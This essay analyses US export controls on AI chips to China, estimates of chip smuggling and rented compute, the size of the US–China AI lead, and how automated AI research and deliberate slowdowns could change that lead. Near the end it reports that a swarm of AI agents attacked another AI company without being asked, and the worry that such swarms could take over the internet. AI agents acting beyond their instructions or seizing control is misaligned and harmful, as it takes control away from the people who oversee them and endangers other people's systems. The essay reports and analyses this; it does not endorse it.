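The government tightened the controls again in 2026. On 31 May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, a requirement that had become unclear after the government withdrew the diffusion rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In mid-November BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to GPUs, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

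Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit also applies to chips already in place and to the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, 750 H100s running with perfect efficiency would need almost three years to train it. Access up to the limit is therefore enough for small experiments and for running finished models, but not for training a frontier model in a useful time.

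The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories such as TSMC's.

### How fewer chips lead to later models

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas to test, and each test takes 1,000 chips for a week. The tests take two weeks with 50,000 chips and 20 weeks with 5,000. A training run that takes three months on 20,000 chips would then take a year on 5,000. The laboratory with 5,000 chips can either finish much later or do a run a quarter of the size and get a weaker model.

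A real laboratory doesn't fall that far behind, because it can learn from others' results. But a chip shortage also causes losses outside research. Chips used to serve customers can't be used for experiments, and a laboratory that can't serve many customers earns less to spend on chips. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The shortage also limits copying because, as IFP notes, smaller models gain less from distillation.

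IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China, but that American companies can use only about 10 times as much as Chinese companies can. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation from compute ratios, a 10-fold advantage corresponds to a lag of 10 months and a 50-fold to 100-fold advantage to a lag of 17 to 20 months. On these figures, getting around the controls shortens the lag of Chinese laboratories by seven to ten months.

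### Where Chinese companies get their chips

Chips bought before a rule takes effect keep working afterwards. DeepSeek succeeded partly because it bought many chips just before the controls began, according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Huawei also stockpiled parts. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 used TSMC processors and memory from South Korean companies, and estimates that the company will use up these stocks in 2026.

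**Smuggling.** *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), the most detailed estimate, puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute at that time and about as much as xAI had.

Epoch estimated the total amount of smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that court cases and news reports said had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors say people connected to the manufacturer Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Another case involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres, though this does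 not prove that the missing chips went to China. Epoch guessed that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, allowed for false allegations, and got a total of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For its second method, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells, and got about 700,000 chips. The two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. The total is close to the known cases if the authorities detect 80% of smuggling, but several times larger if they detect 10%.

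Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, 80,000 Hours reports, so enforcement in one or two countries can have a large effect, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

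Data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented chips to Chinese customers since 2022. IFP expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). IFP made this forecast before the new rule could have any effect.

Renting matters more for frontier models than its share of compute suggests, because it provides the newest chips in large clusters. The White House linked Kimi K3 to banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, which it says Moonshot used through a cloud service. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance also train their main models in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four engineers from one Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model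 on about 300 rented servers, because the company found this quicker than sending the data over the internet.

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are also much slower. The most powerful, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100. Adjusted for speed, Huawei will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia about 23 million, so Huawei's total will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

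Memory limits Huawei's output more than any other part. Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, or 16%. About half of those chips use slower ordinary memory, and most of the others depend on the foreign stockpile of HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home that year, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

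Other estimates are similar. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes more chips than most analysts expect, and still puts its compute at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2% as much compute as the United States in 2026. The size of the gap depends partly on the precision of the arithmetic, because Nvidia's newest chips are especially fast at 4-bit operations. IFP calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in compute made in 2026 would be 21-fold or 49-fold, depending on whether 8-bit or 4-bit operations are counted.

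Huawei's share of the world total is small, but its output could add substantially to China's supply. Epoch's smuggling figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 880,000 more in one year would increase that by almost half. It is unclear whether Huawei can repeat this in 2027 without the stockpile.

China legally imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits.

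Losing any one of these sources of compute would change the lag less than its size suggests. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, losing them would increase the American compute advantage by half, which adds about two months to the lag under the formula. That figure uses Epoch's middle estimate, and its full interval gives one to four months. If rented chips supply a quarter, losing them would add a little over one month for the country as a whole. A laboratory that trains its best model on rented chips would lose much more time until it found replacements.

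These conversions are only as accurate as the totals they use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its estimate as accurate to within a factor of ten and very unlikely to be much more accurate than that. An error of a factor of ten would change the calculated lag by 10 months.

### Why the controls act slowly

A ban on new purchases lets a company keep the chips it already has. Suppose China's stock of chips would double every year without a new rule. If the rule halves purchases, China would have 25% fewer chips than otherwise after one year, 38% fewer after two and 44% fewer after three. The table converts these shortfalls to months of lag, again assuming that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, and does the same for a rule that stops all purchases.

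| Time since the rule | Months added if purchases halve | Months added if purchases stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 9.2 |

These figures are for the backward-looking gap. If purchases stopped completely, the forward-looking gap would be far longer, because the follower could improve only through better algorithms.

Chips take time to affect models, because data centres have to install them and a large training run takes about three months. Under the remote-access rule, operators that already serve Chinese customers can continue without a licence for 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027. If a Chinese laboratory loses its rented chips then, its first weaker or delayed model might come out in the middle of 2027. Models released in late 2026 therefore provide no evidence about whether the rule works.

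Controls on chipmaking equipment take the longest to have an effect, because they limit how many factories China can build and how good its chips will be years later. China's own machines for printing the most advanced circuits probably won't be ready until after 2030, according to Epoch AI. Until then, the factories that make Huawei's chips will fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

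BIS has also changed its policy often enough to weaken the controls. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, during which smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips, according to the Financial Times report that Epoch cites. The remote-access rule may face a challenge in court because BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and it backed a bill that would have given it the power to control remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. BIS now claims that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which will probably surprise many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

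### Evidence that the controls work

Chinese companies' efforts to get American chips are some of the best evidence that Huawei's chips are not an equally good substitute. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so a laboratory that pays this premium gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for its money.

Leaders of top Chinese laboratories also blame the export controls for their lack of compute and worry about falling further behind, Anthropic reports. An executive of a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But Anthropic does not name any of these people in its summary and has an interest in the policy. The executives may have their own reasons for blaming American law when they fall short. Still, they are not simply repeating Beijing's official position, which is that the controls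 are futile.

### Evidence that they do not

US export controls on AI chips have been in force since October 2022. Since then, China's measured lag has fallen from 14 months to about five, and the gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's scores has also shrunk. If the controls were very effective, the gap would probably have widened.

Supporters reply that the Chinese laboratories caught up by using banned chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import, according to Business Standard. If he is right, Kimi K3 is evidence that the controls leak, not that compute doesn't matter. However, controls that leak this much have achieved little, whatever they might do with better enforcement.

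Shortages may also have made Chinese companies more efficient. Chan told Congress that limited access to compute and capital was one reason China's AI industry concentrates on efficient models, widespread adoption and physical uses such as robots. This could help China economically even if its best models stay behind. Anthropic and Anson Ho respond that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute.

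The strongest long-term objection to the controls is that they create a market for China's own chipmakers. Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024, and Bernstein analysts estimated in early 2026 that its share could fall to about 8%, Tom's Hardware reports. The research firm TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's high-end market in 2026. American Affairs (2026) argues that Chinese makers of chip-making equipment are already on the rise and will dramatically affect the global industry by the end of the decade.

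Anthropic points out that China's main industrial programmes to replace foreign chips began years before the US controls, and Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 also pushed buyers towards Huawei. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American sales would increase China's total compute rather than replace Huawei's chips. This argument is convincing for the next year or two but weaker for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may be able to make many more chips.

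### How many months the controls add

There is no controlled comparison for measuring how the export controls affect China's lag. No similar country was free to buy any chips it wanted, and China's distillation, funding and research all changed in the same years as the controls. The H20 ban was too short to serve as a test. The remote-access rule may provide a better one, because it should affect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad much more than those that use chips in China. If the models of companies that rent abroad fall behind the others in 2027, that would be useful evidence of the controls' effect, even though the two groups differ in other ways.

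For now, estimating how much the controls add to China's lag depends on guessing how much compute Chinese companies would have without them. They would still have less money than American companies. The AI Futures Project reported that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. With the same budget and no controls, they would have had 1.6 times as much compute, which would have shortened their lag by about two months.

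A larger estimate comes from assuming that, without the controls, the gap in compute would be no wider than the gap in spending. The American advantage is 10-fold to 16-fold in compute, by IFP's figures, but was only about fourfold in spending. Without the controls, Chinese companies would then have 2.5 to 4 times as much compute, which would shorten their lag by four to six months. This may overstate the effect of the controls, because American companies have increased their spending enormously since 2025.

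| Assumption | Extra compute without controls | Months added if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Months added if it grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only raise the price by 60% | 1.6 times | 2 | 3 |
| Compute gap would shrink from 10-fold to 4-fold | 2.5 times | 4 | 6 |
| Compute gap would shrink from 16-fold to 4-fold | 4 times | 6 | 9 |
| Controls explain a whole 10-fold gap | 10 times | 10 | 15 |

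The last row is close to IFP's reasoning. IFP attributes the whole 10-fold advantage to the controls, citing its own forthcoming work for the figure. This attribution would be right only if Chinese companies could afford as much compute as American ones without the controls, which is very unlikely given their revenues.

The most plausible range is therefore two to six months, or up to nine if effective compute grows slowly. A lab with more chips would also gain more from distillation, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than one calculated from compute alone.

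### Forecasts under different policies

The table sets out what three organisations expect from weaker and stronger controls.

| Source | Policy | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Enforcement stays weak | 3 to 6 months through 2028, close to zero by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Strong enforcement, including equipment | A strong lead in 2027 that lasts to 2035 and beyond |
| IFP | Controls as they were in mid-2026 | About 8 months |
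| IFP | Tighter controls and no adversarial distillation | Over 2 years in the best case |
| Anthropic | Loopholes stay open or widen | A few months in 2028 |
| Anthropic | Loopholes and distillation both closed | 12 to 24 months in 2028 |

Anthropic's May 2026 claim of a 12-to-24-month US lead over China has had the most attention. With that lead, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic wanted action against distillation and tighter rules on smuggling, foreign data centres and chip-making equipment. It gave no calculation for the 12 to 24 months.

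Anthropic cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the compute formula, that advantage implies a lag of roughly 11 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 16 months if it grows sixfold, so the lower end of Anthropic's range is reasonable if copying stops completely. A lag of 24 months would take a 225-fold advantage at the faster rate or a 36-fold one at the slower rate. IFP thinks the advantage could go well over 100-fold with its preferred controls, but no study that Anthropic cites supports a ratio that high. Chinese laboratories would also keep learning from published papers and from staff who move, so 24 months looks like an upper limit.

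IFP's best case depends on similar assumptions. It starts with eight months, then adds seven for ending distillation and "several months" for tighter controls. The total exceeds two years only if "several" means more than nine. This is consistent with the formula, in which going from a 10-fold to a 100-fold advantage adds 10 months, but a 100-fold advantage would take years to build because China would keep the chips it already has.

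The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the forecast in *AI 2027*, estimates that the US had about 75% of the world's AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, a fivefold advantage. But it assumes that China brings most of its chips together in one national effort with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The advantage would then be only 1.5-fold to 2-fold, and the lead three to six months, compared with the two or three months the formula would give.

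The Chinese government could undo much of the controls' effect without importing any chips if it pooled those its companies have. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba were still developing rival models in late 2026, so the assumption that China would begin pooling its compute that year looks premature.

### Who gains from the policy

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories for customers and needs the same scarce chips. IFP notes that every chip that goes to China is one that American organisations cannot use. Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead would make it easier to agree on safety measures with China, so commercial interest is not its only stated reason for supporting export controls.

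The best-known critics of the controls are not neutral judges of how well they work, though their arguments may still be right. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that the controls had failed and that China was "nanoseconds behind". He wanted to sell Chinese developers more Nvidia chips to keep them using the company's hardware. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, pushed for looser restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies at the time, though Sacks says ethics officials approved his position.

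The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that analysts expect the new US rule to slow data centre investment in Southeast Asia, particularly in Malaysia, and think China may retaliate. They also found drafting errors in the rule and a loophole that still lets Chinese companies lease data centres in the United States.

The AI Futures Project has no obvious commercial stake and says it would prefer an agreement between the US and China to a race. It thinks better enforcement of the controls would cost a few hundred million dollars at most. But its case for enforcement depends on timing. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is weak, and in the late 2030s if enforcement is strong and covers equipment and parts. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, as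 the project expects, Chinese factories will be too late to matter. If that happens in the 2030s, the project agrees that China would be in a strong position.

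## Projecting the gap to transformative AI

The gaps measured so far come from years when people did most AI research. As AI systems take over that work (*AI research automation*), the leader and the follower both speed up, though perhaps not by the same amount. A four-month gap in 2026 may therefore grow or shrink by the time somebody builds transformative AI. Much more could also happen in four months by then.

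### How much progress fits into a lead

Suppose a leader builds a model that can do most AI research, and its rival is four months behind. Both have progressed at the same normal pace until then, but the new model makes the leader five times as fast. The rival continues at the normal pace and builds an equivalent model four months later. The lead is still four months in calendar time, but the leader has made 20 months of normal progress in that time.

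In general, a lead of *W* months at *s* times the normal pace contains

progress = *s* × *W*

months of ordinary progress. At the ECI frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, 20 months is about 23 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Someone who worries that a careless rival will build a dangerous system needs to know how long the lead would last in calendar time. The amount of progress made during the lead matters more for judging how much research the leader could finish, or how badly it would outmatch the rival by the end.

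Once the rival has crossed the threshold, the gap depends on how fast it progresses. If it also becomes five times as fast, it reaches the leader's month-four level in month eight and stays four months behind. If a shortage of chips limits it to twice the normal pace, it needs 10 months to make the same 20 months of progress, and reaches that level 10 months after the leader.

The rival's pace before the threshold depends partly on what it can learn from the leader. The paces in this table are invented for illustration.

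| Follower | Pace | Reaches the threshold after | Leader's progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the leader as much as before | Normal | 4 months | 20 months |
| Can use the leader's new model | Twice normal | 2 months | 10 months |
| Cut off from the leader's models | Half normal | 8 months | 40 months |

In the second case, the leader sells access to the new model, so the rival can train on its answers (distillation) and use it to do research. This earns the leader money but shortens its lead. In the third case, the leader keeps the new model private and blocks copying of the older ones, so the rival loses help it used to have.

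### How the window changes before the threshold

In practice automation increases gradually, and both sides speed up on the way to the threshold. If a laboratory's pace depended only on how capable its own models were, the follower would repeat the leader's path four months later, however steep the path became. The window would stay at four months for every capability. It changes only if the follower takes more or less time than the leader to cover the same ground:

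new window = old window + follower's time − leader's time.

On ECI, OpenAI's lead over Chinese laboratories has both shrunk and grown. OpenAI took 18 months to get from GPT-4 to o1-mini, while Chinese laboratories took about eight months to get from matching GPT-4 to matching o1-mini, so the lead shrank from 14 months to about four. OpenAI then took seven months to get from o1-mini to o3, while Chinese laboratories took 12 months to match o3 after matching o1-mini, so the lead grew to more than nine months.

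The same arithmetic applies to automation. Suppose transformative AI is 24 months of ordinary progress beyond the follower's present level, the leader covers this distance at twice the normal pace, and the window starts at four months.

| Follower's pace | Follower's time | Window at transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 times normal | 16 months | 8 months |
| Twice normal | 12 months | 4 months |
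| 3 times normal | 8 months | None |

A follower could make the same advances faster than the leader did because it knows which methods worked. The main disagreement about future leads is whether followers will do so.

### Why the lead might widen

The best reason to expect a longer lead is that automating AI research makes chips more important. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026 he thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

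A simple formula makes the effect clearer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

By this formula, a follower with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute makes discoveries 32% as fast. When AI systems do the research, labour also depends on chips, because every copy of a model needs some to run. The follower then has a tenth of the labour as well, and makes discoveries 10% as fast. This calculation leaves out copying, which is how followers have kept up so far, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

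IFP warns that automation inside a leading company could also create a growing gap between the models it uses and those available to the public. Even if the delay before public release stays the same, this gap grows as research speeds up. At double speed, six weeks of research produces as much progress as three months at the normal pace.

### Why it might not

AI systems doing research would still have to wait for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated that if AI multiplied research labour 1,000-fold, with every copy as good as the best human researchers, progress would be only 25 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives a similar figure of about 32, the square root of 1,000. Waiting for experiments limits how much progress the leader can make during its lead, but it does little to shorten the lead, because the follower has even fewer chips for experiments.

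Diminishing returns help the follower more than the leader. As the easy improvements run out, the leader has to do more work for each new one, while a follower that learns which idea succeeded can skip the search. If progress stopped at some level, every follower that kept going would eventually catch up. In the first example, if that ceiling were 20 months of ordinary progress past the threshold, the leader would reach it in month four and an equally fast rival in month eight.

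Leaks also become more valuable, because when AI development moves at five times the normal pace, a model stolen a few months into the lead contains a great deal of progress. Companies could tighten security, but the AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if the measures were very strict, such as moving them to a military base and banning phones.

Automation may also not speed up any developer very much. IFP considers it possible that fully automating AI research would only keep the present trend going, as improvements get harder to find. A shortage of data could also slow progress, or progress could stay confined to areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. In that case, the gaps of recent years are a fair guide to the future gap.

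### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

The first developer could make the most progress during its lead if AI systems kept improving their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips, which researchers call a *software-only singularity*. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

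Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in four months, and can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes three months and the one after that two and a quarter. If each takes three times as much work, the times grow to six months and then nine. In this simple case, progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. The threshold is lower if experiments matter too, because by Cotra's formula twice the labour with the same compute produces only 1.4 times as many discoveries.

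In the accelerating case, a rival that starts four months later stays four months behind, but the gap in efficiency keeps growing. After four months the leader is one doubling ahead. After 14 months the leader has completed seven doublings and the rival three, so the leader's algorithms are 16 times as efficient as the rival's.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has a toy model of this process. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, in around a year. But the model assumes that a software-only singularity is possible, which is the point in dispute.

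### Anthropic's own measurements

Most public evidence about the automation of AI research comes from the AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure does not mean that research was 26% faster, since Claude may have led the easier work and people still had to do the rest.

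Another measure is the amount of code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He also had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

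Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, for instance, more compute. In August Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, though it thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

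*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible, and the change since August is smaller than it looks because the policy counts expected progress.

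### METR's assessment

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studied internal benchmark scores and data on compute and headcount, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

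The main public measurement behind this uses Anthropic's own version of ECI. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of ordinary progress in one year. Part of the evidence comes from three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that a single jump at Claude Mythos explained the data. The gaps in earlier sections are based on public models, so they would mostly not reflect such an acceleration.

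METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

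If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. By her formula, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about 10 times.

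In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated the increase at about 12 times on average. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and she calls her estimate very uncertain.

There are several reasons to be careful with METR's result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also set none of the ECI records between April 2025 and April 2026, so some of its later speed could have come from catching up to OpenAI, which would not make the frontier move faster.

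Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions, partly because the details might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, part of Anthropic's speed depends on knowledge that could leak.

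Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures with the arrival of reasoning models, but this did not give a lasting advantage because rivals soon had such models too. A speed-up from automating AI research could spread in the same way if it comes mostly from methods, but less easily if it comes from running many copies of a private model.

### The AI 2027 lead and newer forecasts

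In *AI 2027*, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It steals American methods and finished models but never fully closes the gap. Apart from Kokotajlo's concession about the American companies, the authors have mainly revised their dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier.

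METR's report changed their forecasts much more. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Using several methods, they all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company has reached this milestone roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

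| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in how well AI chooses experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

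Most of these methods rely on data about Anthropic, so they are less independent than a reader might assume from the number of rows. Staff's estimates of their own speed-up may also be too high. The group says that the forecast may contain modelling errors because the group published it quickly.

The claim by Lifland and colleagues that matters most for the lead is that China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, if a company trains such a system soon.

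Other forecasters are less certain about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. In February 2026, METR's Kwa used a simple model to project that 99% of AI research tasks would be automated in about 2032. IFP noted in August that Epoch's independent testing showed no recent speed-up. In a September interview for *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch said he did not think the companies' published figures were very strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding tool every month, but he thought this could partly reflect a switch from other tools.

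The strongest evidence against a 2027 date comes from AI's performance on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. METR measured Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, while Naam's data cover messier tasks at other companies, so both could be right. If they are, AI may be improving quickly on tests but slowly as an independent researcher, which would delay its effect on any developer's lead.

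### What a faster pace would do to today's gap

METR's finding implies a longer lead for Anthropic only if its rivals sped up less, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI, Google or a Chinese laboratory. A range of assumptions is therefore more useful than a single forecast. If the leader reaches transformative AI at the end of 2027, and Chinese laboratories are now 11 months behind (the middle of the corrected estimates), the leader passed the Chinese laboratories' present level 11 months ago and needs another 12 months. It would therefore take 23 months to get from that level to transformative AI.

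If Chinese laboratories also take 23 months, the window stays at 11 months. They took about a quarter less time than the Americans to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5.3 Codex's, but since o1-mini they have taken slightly longer than the Americans. If they take 20% less time than the leader, the window shrinks to six months, and if they take 20% more, it grows to 16. At five times the normal pace, an 11-month window would contain more than four and a half years of ordinary progress.

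For the leading closed laboratories, the same assumptions and a median window of about three months give a range of zero to six months. Neither range accounts for theft or deliberate slowing. Anthropic has already announced that it will start training its next model at least six weeks late, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A later date makes the projection much less certain. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2032, the leader takes 83 months to reach it, and a 20% difference in that time is almost 17 months. Chinese laboratories could then have caught up completely, or be more than two years behind.

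## What slowing down does to a lead

The projections so far assume that the leader goes as fast as it can. A leader that slows down to work on safety uses up some of its lead, but Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones that they would probably slow down too. The leader could therefore probably slow down by more than its lead without being overtaken. The usual view is that it can slow down only by as much as it is ahead, which assumes that followers keep their speed.

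### The rule in Amodei's essay

The best-known version of the rule comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet.

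Amodei now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it to make AI systems behave as intended. He does not want to halt training, and he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

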